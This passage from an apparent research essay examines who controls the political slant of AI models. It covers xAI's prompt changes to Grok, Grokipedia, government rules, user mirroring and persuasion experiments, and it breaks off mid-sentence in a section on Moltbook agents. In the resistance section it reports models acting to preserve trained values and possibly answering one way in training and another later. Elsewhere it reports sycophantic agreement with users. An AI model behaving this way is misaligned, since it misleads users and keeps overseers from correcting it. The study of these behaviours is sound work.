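In June 2025, Musk complained about a Grok answer that described right-wing violence as deadlier than left-wing violence. He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes how Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation.

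The worst failure came within days, after xAI changed some of the code behind Grok late on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI suspended its replies. According to The Decoder, xAI said that outdated instructions had accidentally ended up in the prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of surrounding posts, including extremist ones. Outsiders could not fully check this account. Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts, found that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear in the company's published prompt history.

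### How far Grok's answers moved

The New York Times made the best measurement of these changes. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives some of the results. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the 6 July prompt it named the left. It gave the number of genders as "potentially infinite" under the 8 July prompt and as two under the 11 July prompt.

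Operators could change individual answers quickly. According to New England Public Media (2025), when Grok's answer to what most threatened Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates.

Control over the whole set of answers was much less precise. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved right, mainly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. With 41 questions, roughly 14 answers moved in a direction Musk did not want. On 15 July, xAI returned to an earlier prompt.

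The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused most of the slant in the public version, and that xAI could remove that slant by deleting them. But the survey asked Grok isolated questions, whereas on X it replied to people in the middle of arguments. An instruction to be politically incorrect had only a moderate effect on the survey answers, so a developer that relied on such a survey would not have foreseen the instruction's disastrous effect in public.

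When a user asked Grok 4, a version from July 2025, to name in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it reviewed Musk's posts before answering. It also looked for his views on the New York mayoral election, SpaceDaily reports, although in tests by the news agency AFP it did not cite him in most cases. According to The Decoder, xAI's published prompt for the model did not mention Musk's opinions and included an instruction to find sources representing all sides. xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. To stop the model from deferring to Musk, xAI then added an instruction that answers should come from independent analysis.

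Later versions moved further. In February 2026, Musk praised Grok 4.20 for answering "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*. Timoneda's tests are more informative than praise for a single answer. In these tests, a scripted user revealed a political view over several turns, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges counted answers that took no position as refusals and scored the rest from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

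Timoneda gave the same script to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 usually refused to take a position, but when it took one it moved towards the user on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones (higher is more liberal). Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals, averaging 0.83 for strongly conservative users and between 3.9 and 4.7 for liberal ones, depending on how often they had pressed it. With refusals counted as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so reporting only the average would have hidden most of the change.

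These are separately trained models, so the difference probably comes from retraining, but Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it. Some of Grok 4.3's other behaviour would be odd as a deliberate choice. On climate change, where 10 meant the scientific consensus, it scored 9.64 when it knew nothing about the user, 8.35 with users who strongly accepted the science, and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Discussing the subject beforehand seems to have lowered the score whichever side the user took. After three years of effort by xAI, Grok still gave slightly more left-only than right-only answers in the Washington Post's test.

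### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, allows a test on far more text. xAI presents it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia". If xAI had precise control over the articles, one might expect them to be consistently slightly to the right of Wikipedia's, or to favour politicians whom Musk supports.

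Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A classifier estimated, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. The average difference between the two is a biography's lean. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Koch and Posztos then fitted the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia as

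shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

where ideology is a score based on the politician's votes, negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. A Democrat at −0.3 has a predicted shift of about zero. A more liberal Democrat's biography moves left, while that of a Republican at 0.4 moves right by about 0.16. Grokipedia therefore spreads politicians further apart than Wikipedia does, with a small extra push to the right.

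There was no sign of special treatment for Musk's allies. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable races without its money. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the test could have missed slight favouritism.

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They add that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's positions, and that another company's model might write the same way. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used four AI judges instead and found that Grokipedia was biased in favour of most politicians, more so for those on the economic right and less so for the socially liberal. Both studies find some tilt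 to the right, but neither describes a text that simply follows its owner's politics.

"It's not that easy to control," the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times, noting that Grok criticises Musk every day. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* repeats the remark.

### Governments

A government that doesn't build its own model has to work through the companies that do, and the United States has done this as a customer. In July 2025, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limited federal agencies to language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

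*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes how this is supposed to affect a model. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to ask vendors for at least general documentation of the model or system. Agencies may also ask about training, testing, added controls and changes by other companies. A vendor can offer its system prompt as evidence of neutrality, but the guidance doesn't clearly require anyone to test whether the prompt has the intended effect. The paper, presented in June 2026, treats both documents as current policy.

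Reading a prompt is a poor way to check a model. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on prompt instructions and found contradictory claims about how well they work. Models can fail to follow rules in long prompts, and sometimes follow a lower-priority instruction more reliably than a higher one. The reviewers warn that officials may get a "false sense of control". For example, an official who read Grok 4's prompt in July 2025 would have found a request for sources from all sides and nothing about Musk.

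The word "intentionally" also leaves a large gap, because a developer whose model inherited its left lean from the training text has not intentionally encoded anything. An agency could still object, since the order says that models must be neutral, but it would need a measurement, and measurements differ enormously. OpenAI told Miller, a Fox News reporter, that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show detectable political bias. In the Washington Post's test, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments. Both figures could be accurate, since most real conversations are not about politics, and a vendor would prefer the first. Neither figure covers the products that agencies buy, which may have different instructions.

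China's interim measures on generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that endangers national unity, as Timoneda notes. The state holds the company responsible for the output and lets it decide whether to change the training data, the ratings, the prompt or a filter on the answers.

No test described so far can isolate the effect of these rules, but the results are consistent with strong control over a few subjects. DeepSeek's model took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China that Alali and colleagues asked. In the Post's test, however, it argued against the death penalty, which China retains, though Chinese officials may not care what a chatbot tells Americans about American law. Even if a government can control what a model says about Xinjiang, it has not necessarily given the model a socialist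 outlook.

The same seems true of Russia. *Large Language Models as Political Actors*, which gave the Political Compass test to American, Russian and Chinese chatbots, concludes that the Russian models frame questions in the same Western way as the American ones, despite their ideological differences. The study tested each model only twice, which is very little for a test whose scores vary so much between runs. If the study is right, a state can change a model's conclusions on sensitive matters without changing the assumptions behind its other conclusions.

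### Users and the models that mirror them

Businesses and users have less authority than developers, who train models to put the developer's rules first. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that allowed the model to ignore a user who demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Users may still affect what a model says without asking for anything, because models adapt to what they know about the person.

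*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports a test of this in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers were personalised, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

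With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party on average. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, an answer in the middle would move to about the 54th percentile. The answers changed in what they emphasised, but the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

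The Princeton results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. The effect could be larger than they measured. Even with memory off, a model may still receive a user's name and rough location, so the comparison answers may have been partly personalized. Participants could also hide parts of their answers before sharing them. But even twice the measured effect would be small, and few users would notice it in a single answer.

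This hardly counts as control by the user, since these people had not asked for answers that suited their party, and most would not have known they were getting them. Timoneda gives the usual explanation for such behaviour, which is that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their judgments teaches models to agree. If so, the mirroring is a side effect of how developers train models.

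The same effect was much stronger in Timoneda's experiment, because the scripted users stated their views just before asking. The table gives the results for abortion on the 0 to 10 scale, for users ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

| Model | Answers refused | Range of average positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
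| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92% of the time overall, but it took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. When a model refuses this often, its average position is based on a small and possibly unusual set of answers, so the figures for GPT are the most reliable.

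A model that perfectly mirrored its users would carry no ideology of its own. It would be like a preacher who recites Catholic doctrine to Catholics and Protestant doctrine to Protestants. Real models don't mirror perfectly, and what remains can be separated out with a simple line:

position = a + b × u

Here u is the user's view, from −2 for strongly conservative to +2 for strongly liberal, b is how far the model's answer moves for each step in u, and a is its position when the user has revealed nothing. For GPT, b was 0.79 and a was 6.79. The line predicts 8.37 for a strong liberal and 5.21 for a strong conservative, close to the measured averages of 8.40 and 4.82. A model that only mirrored its users would have an a of 5, the midpoint, and would oppose abortion with conservatives as firmly as it supported it with liberals. GPT agreed with liberals but offered conservatives a compromise.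 That difference comes from GPT itself, and Grok 4.3's answers show a similar one in the other direction.

All six models moved towards the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so all of them can mirror a user's opinion. But none softened its condemnation of Nazism for a sympathetic user, even under pressure, and four barely moved on climate change. Developers have evidently trained some positions firmly enough that a user can't shift them by stating an opinion.

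### Resistance, inertia and imprecise control

The strongest argument that models are independent of the control of those who run them is that they may resist being changed. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which some models acted, during tests, to keep the values that earlier training gave them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their values were reversed. This also supports the argument, but it is only a stated preference.

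However, an operator may fail to get the message it wants because its control is imprecise, not because the model resists. The pattern of errors can help tell the two apart. If the model resists, its errors should lean toward the old message, and that message should return after each correction. Imprecise control should also produce errors unrelated to the old message, including some that overshoot the target.

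Most of Grok's errors are consistent with xAI having imprecise control over the model. When Grok praised Hitler, it went further than anything xAI said it wanted. When it consulted Musk's posts, it deferred too much to its owner. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians left and the most conservative ones right. The strongest possible sign of resistance is that a third of Grok's answers moved left in July 2025, but a model that resisted change would have kept its old answers. The instruction to think independently may have had different effects on different subjects.

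A leaning can also persist because training never touched it, which a developer may mistake for resistance to training. When raters ignore politics, preference training leaves a model's odds of giving each political answer unchanged, and Tam's probe suggests that partisan structure can remain in a model that gives neutral answers. Liu and colleagues corrected this kind of leaning fairly easily, with a balanced second round of fine-tuning that brought every copy of their model back to the middle. But their model was small and the target was simple survey answers, so a large assistant may be harder to adjust.

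The independence test is whether the operator can readily change a leaning, regardless of whether it persists because the model acts to protect it or because no one has tried hard enough to change it. The reason matters more for predicting what happens next. If no one has tried hard enough, more training should change the leaning. But a model that acts to keep its values might give the desired answers during training and different ones later, which would lead the developer to overestimate its control over the model.

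When operators' control is imprecise, part of a model's message seems to come from outside their intentions, which could also be taken as a form of autonomy. But scattered errors are not enough to make an ideology, and most of Grok's were unconnected. Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum more regularly, an effect that may be unintended, but it does so in both directions and favours no clear side. xAI also controls the encyclopedia and could delete it at any time.

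### Openly released models

A developer can fully remove a model from use only if it has kept the model on its own computers. xAI could suspend Grok's replies in July 2025 because every reply came from a system it ran. Users can no longer query Grok 3, and Timoneda could compare it with its successor only because the February conversations had been saved.

Google, Mistral and DeepSeek published the weights of the models in Timoneda's experiment, and so gave up the power to change what those models say. Timoneda ran Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on local machines, without the developers' involvement. A developer can release a better version and ask people to switch, but it can't recall the copies they already have.

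Publishing a model's weights gives control to anyone who has a copy. That person can write the instructions, retrain the model and remove positions that the developer worked hard to put in. An open model is therefore more independent of its developer than a closed one but, if anything, less independent of the person running it. Many people who run open models will never retrain them, so those models keep the political leaning they had at release. This makes them more stable than a commercial chatbot, whose developer may change its politics from month to month.

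Governments lose some control as well. A regulator can pressure the developer and companies that offer the model as a service, but copies on private computers are much harder to find. If China's rules have shaped DeepSeek's answers about Xinjiang, copies downloaded in countries where those rules don't apply will still give those answers, though anyone there with the skill and equipment can train them away. Every running copy still has someone who can change it or switch it off, but nobody can do that to all the copies at once.

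## Whether models shift users' views without being told to

A slant that no operator chose matters to other people only if it affects readers. Most experiments on AI and public opinion can't show whether it does, because the researchers told the model which side to take.

### Three kinds of influence

Persuasion counts as instructed whenever somebody chose the side the model favours, even if a company sets a writing tool to favour one policy and the tool's users never find out.

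A model may also influence people by agreeing with them. A user who complains about immigration and gets a sympathetic answer may come away more certain of their view. In this case the view came from the user, and the model would also have encouraged someone with the opposite complaint.

Only a latent slant, one that neither the operator nor the user asked for, could count as the model's own influence and so bear directly on whether the model carries ideology on its own account.

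A source can shift people's views without having aims of its own. Suppose the volunteers who write an encyclopedia mostly sympathise with trade unions. None of them wants to convert anyone, but in articles on strikes they put the workers' grievances in the second paragraph and the employers' losses in the ninth. Readers come away slightly fonder of unions, though nobody ordered that effect and the encyclopedia has no aims. Its editors could also rewrite the articles next week.

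Such a slant can be hard to notice. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found that many of Grokipedia's closely resemble Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's relative shift to the right appears mainly in the articles that differ, so a reader who checked only a few of the similar ones would miss it.

A language model does more than an encyclopedia, because it writes a new answer to each question and can bring the same slant to a speech or budget it helps draft. The tests of commitment and control address whether this makes it more of an agent. The influence test measures only whether its slant shifts people's views.

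### Readers of default summaries

The most direct evidence comes from Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments.

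One group read summaries taken from Wikipedia, and another read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to write as a "historian and teacher". Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries that the researchers had deliberately made liberal or conservative. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Cohen's d, in the last column, is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

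| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers about half as far as the ones written to be liberal. A difference of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. Shu and colleagues describe it as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is, because 3.47 and 3.57 are both about halfway between those two answers.

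The estimate is also imprecise. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 478 people and the standard error of d was about 0.065, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.27. Shu and colleagues also analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and found no statistically significant effect of the default summaries in any of the three. Samples a third of the size would often be too small to detect such a small effect, but a further analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect within these political groups. Because the overall result is so close to the threshold for significance, the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

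The choice of events might explain part of the result. Both the strike and the protest for minority representation were for left-wing causes, and any vivid account of them could make readers more sympathetic. However, Shu and colleagues found in a supplementary analysis that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, including protests against unions and riots against Black Americans. It did so even without the instruction to write as a historian.

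Wikipedia isn't neutral either, so the experiment measures how far GPT-4o's effect differs from Wikipedia's, not from that of an impartial history. This is arguably the better comparison for estimating social effects, because many people who now ask a chatbot about a strike in 1919 would once have looked it up on Wikipedia.

### Slants that researchers chose

Experiments that deliberately slant a model at least show how a slant affects people who don't know about it. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) made liberal, conservative and neutral versions of GPT-3.5 and had 299 Democrats and Republicans each talk to one of them. In one task, people learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. More than 80% of the opening questions simply asked what the topic was.

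On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative model moved Democrats towards support (coefficient 0.98) and the liberal model moved them away (−0.85), both compared with the neutral model. The coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, so 0.98 means that the odds of a more conservative change of opinion were about 2.7 times (e^0.98) as high as with the neutral model.

In the other task, which was closer to a real decision, people played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed their budget to the model, discussed it and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6.

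The biased and neutral models used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations. The conservative model stressed security, for example, while the liberal one more often brought up fairness and equality. A latent slant could work the same way, since a model can favour some considerations over others in an accurate answer even if nobody told it to persuade.

About 54% of those who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. This comparison is weak because the groups were small and people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias.

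Fisher and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that on topics liberals usually support, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal model moved them no further. The shift might reflect a latent slant in the model, or it might come from learning about the subject at all. One of the two topics was the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trade in illegally taken wildlife, and many people who had never heard of it would approve of it once they had. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that read about the law from another source.

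In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether warnings help. They built a writing application that suggested phrases of about 24 words as people typed, which they could accept by pressing a key. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions that favoured it. Those shown the suggestions ended up with opinions nearly half a point closer to them, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they wrote had less effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

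In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. People's opinions moved towards the suggestions in both directions. Telling them that the tool was biased, whether before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift. Most people who saw biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced.

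This extends an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, one of the same researchers. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that Jakesch had more than 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion. But neither of the two *Science Advances* experiments followed people over time, nor did Fisher and colleagues, so these studies don't show whether the new opinions lasted.

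### Trials of open persuasion

In the largest experiments, researchers told models to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The issues were politically balanced, and each model argued for the position the researchers gave it. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

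Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasive strategies. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. Chatbots also supply facts in ordinary answers, so if a chatbot has a latent slant in which facts it selects, it is already using the most effective strategy, though much less intensively.

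Conversation was also more persuasive than a written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Shu and colleagues had people read fixed summaries, so a latent slant might have more effect in a conversation, where users can ask follow-up questions. But users can also ask for the other side, which an ordinary chatbot would usually give.

A model can become more persuasive without being given a new political position to promote. In a direct comparison, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than an August 2024 version. The main difference between them was post-training, which presumably wasn't intended to make the model more persuasive about British politics. Even so, both versions argued for whatever position the researchers chose, so the later one was only a more persuasive instrument.

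Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran trials during real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The effects were larger than the usual effects of video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the trials. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

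*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the first experiment, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved people 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. The models' advantage seems to have come from saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they did no better than the debaters who had been coached with the AI.

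When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. Models had also raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as the canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

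These trials show that models can be very persuasive on behalf of whoever instructs them. They probably also give an upper limit for the effect of latent slant, since an ordinary chatbot isn't told to persuade. The shift in Shu and colleagues' experiment was about 2.5% of the length of the five-point scale, compared with 9.4% for the average persuasive conversation in 2025. This comparison is rough because the topics and questions were so different.

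### Agreement with the user

The Transmitter describes a March 2026 study in *Science* that tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Users trusted the agreeable answers more and often called the models that gave them "objective" or "fair". Warning users about sycophancy may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal issue with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as justified. Labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them.

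A chatbot that agrees with its users could still affect politics. If it makes liberals surer of liberal views and conservatives surer of conservative ones, people move further apart even though the average opinion stays the same. But a model that only reflects its users' views has no ideology of its own.

A chatbot's agreement with its users is easy to confuse with a latent slant, since either could make a liberal user more liberal. A slant shows when people with opposite views move in the same direction, or when one side gets more agreement than the other. GPT-5.5, for example, agreed with liberals about abortion but offered conservatives a compromise.

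### From one reader to a population

An effect too small for any reader to notice can still matter if it reaches enough people. Here is a hypothetical calculation. Suppose attitudes to some policy follow a normal distribution, and exactly half the population supports it. A latent slant then moves everyone 0.05 standard deviations towards support, about a third of the effect that Shu and colleagues measured. The share of people who cross from opposition to support is

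Φ(0.05) − Φ(0) = 0.520 − 0.500 = 0.02

with Φ as in the formula for models' choices between outcomes. About 2% of people cross the median. In a country with 50 million voters, that is a million people, and it would be enough to decide a close referendum.

Nobody has measured a shift like this in a real population, and it is unrealistic to assume that everyone's views would move. The total depends first on how many people ask a model about the policy. If only a quarter of the population did, 0.5% would switch sides instead of 2%. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, including about politics, but it is hard to get people to discuss one policy for a quarter of an hour outside a paid survey.

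*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a publicly debated topic. Readers' attitudes, intentions and policy support were closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. Attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page, where a search engine would normally put it. The researchers chose the slant, but a model's latent slant in search summaries would also reach many people who never open a chatbot.

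The total also depends on whether the effects last and whether they add up. Suppose someone reads one slanted answer about the policy every month, each answer adds a shift s, and a share r of any shift survives until the next one. The shift just after reading approaches

s / (1 − r)

With s at 0.05 and r at 0.4, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found after a month, the result is 0.083 standard deviations, and about 3.3% of people would cross the median. If nothing faded, twelve answers would add up to 0.6 standard deviations, and about 23% would cross. The 23% figure isn't believable, partly because a twelfth answer would repeat much of the first, but the gap between the two percentages shows how much the result depends on persistence.

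The follow-ups don't settle which is closer. A steady loss of 60% a month would leave practically nothing after ten months, but 14% of the shift remained in the 2026 study. The two studies used different models and people, but they suggest that a small part of a shift may last much longer than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, a press release about the history experiment, includes a comment that the effects "are modest but could compound" for frequent users. That is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

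Finally, the net effect depends on whether models lean the same way. If 70% of users had a model that moved them left and 30% had one that moved them equally far right, the net change in the example would fall from 2% to 0.8%. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the opposite possibility, that one biased model used by many people could sway a whole population. In the Washington Post's test, most chatbots leaned left, but Gemini nearly always gave both sides, so the effect would depend on which chatbots people use.

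Whether models shift users' views also depends on what people use them for. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI summaries of news mostly reduce political bias. When a summary did add a slant to a neutral article, the slant usually matched the outlet's own. About 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries, and only 1% received left-leaning ones. But on immigration, 10% of neutral articles shifted left and 2% shifted right. A model that summarises someone else's text apparently has less opportunity to add its own slant than one that writes a history from scratch, but it can still do so on particular topics.

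### Single opinions and whole outlooks

These experiments measured opinions on particular issues, and one might object that an ideology is something deeper. A reader who thinks slightly better of strikes after reading a page about the Seattle strike has not become a socialist. People's values, such as how much they care about fairness or authority, are generally thought to change much more slowly than their opinions on issues like fracking. On this view, the experiments show that models can slightly shift survey answers, but not whether they spread an ideology.

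No one has shown a model converting people to a new outlook, but the objection applies a stricter standard to models than anyone applies to human carriers of ideology. A newspaper rarely argues for conservatism or socialism as such. Its readers pick up the outlook from how it covers strikes, trials and budgets. If a model leans the same way on hundreds of issues and shifts users' views slightly on each, their opinions will come to fit together as an ideology does, even if no single answer changes what they value.

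A model can also change what people do without changing their values, by influencing which values they apply. Nearly everyone cares about both safety and education. In Fisher and colleagues' study, participants playing mayor had to trade one against the other, and the model's emphasis affected how they did it. A Republican who moves money from policing to schools may still care about order as much as before, while acting on a more liberal view of what a city needs.

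Some evidence suggests that slanted coverage can have political effects beyond survey answers. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Fox's owners and editors were behind its slant, and its viewers watched for months or years, so the figure doesn't apply to chatbots. It does show that a source can change votes gradually through ordinary coverage.

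To find out whether a model changes people's outlooks, researchers would have to measure their opinions on subjects they never discussed with it. Shu and colleagues did a little of this. Their readers learned about particular strikers and protesters, then answered more general questions about strikes and school curricula. In a stronger test, people would use a model for months on whatever they liked, then answer questions about issues that never came up.

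## Whether ideas spread among AI agents without human effort

A creed can outlive its founders because followers recruit other followers. Suppose each follower discusses the creed with k people and persuades a share p of them. A founding group of F people then gains

F × (kp)ⁿ

new followers in the nth round of recruiting. With 100 founders, 20 listeners each and a success rate of 10%, kp is 2 and the fifth round brings in 3,200 people. If the success rate is only 4%, kp is 0.8 and the fifth round brings in 33. A gifted founder can still win a large following when kp is below 1, by preaching to big crowds, but the creed fades once the founder stops.

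A chatbot that shifts its users' views is at most like that founder. Its ideas would pass the reproduction test only if they kept spreading without a person sending them. This is possible in principle among AI agents, because they read one another's messages and keep notes that affect what they do later.

### The religion on Moltbook

In January 2026, AI agents appeared to found a religion on Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit where agents post and people may only watch. Hyde (2026), in *Prophet bots*, reports that Moltbook had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that starts an agent on a schedule and keeps its personality and memories in text files. An agent loses anything not in those files between sessions.

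The religion, Crustafarianism, treats this loss as a kind of death and compares renewal to a crustacean shedding its shell. On 29 January, a post announced the opening of the "Church of Molt" and offered 63 places for prophets. The next day, someone wrote on X that his agent had designed the faith and written its theology while he slept, according to Refresher's *Chatboti si na vlastnej sociálnej sieti založili svoje náboženstvo*. Eurocom's *Феноменът Moltbook* (2026) describes 64 prophets and a shared scripture of 112 verses. The religion's tenets include that memory is sacred and that service is partnership, not obedience. In a prophecy, one agent defined true freedom as finding a master you can trust. Crustafarianism made claims about the world, what matters and even who should rule, so it fits the definition of an ideology reasonably well.

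People had the means and a motive to interfere. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that Moltbook left its database open. The data showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the supposed 1.5 million agents, and the flaw let people post as any agent. Eurocom puts the market value of the largest cryptocurrency linked to Moltbook at about $77 million. In April, a post on X, reproduced in HuffPost Greece's *Κρουσταφαριανισμός*, claimed that the religion had more than 10,000 believers and promoted its token as cheap. Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Melbourne, called Moltbook wonderful performance art and doubted that bots would found a religion entirely on their own.

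### What posting times can show

Li tried to work out how much of this people had prompted, using two weeks of posts and comments from 55,932 agents. OpenClaw wakes an agent every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may tell it to post at any time. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation,

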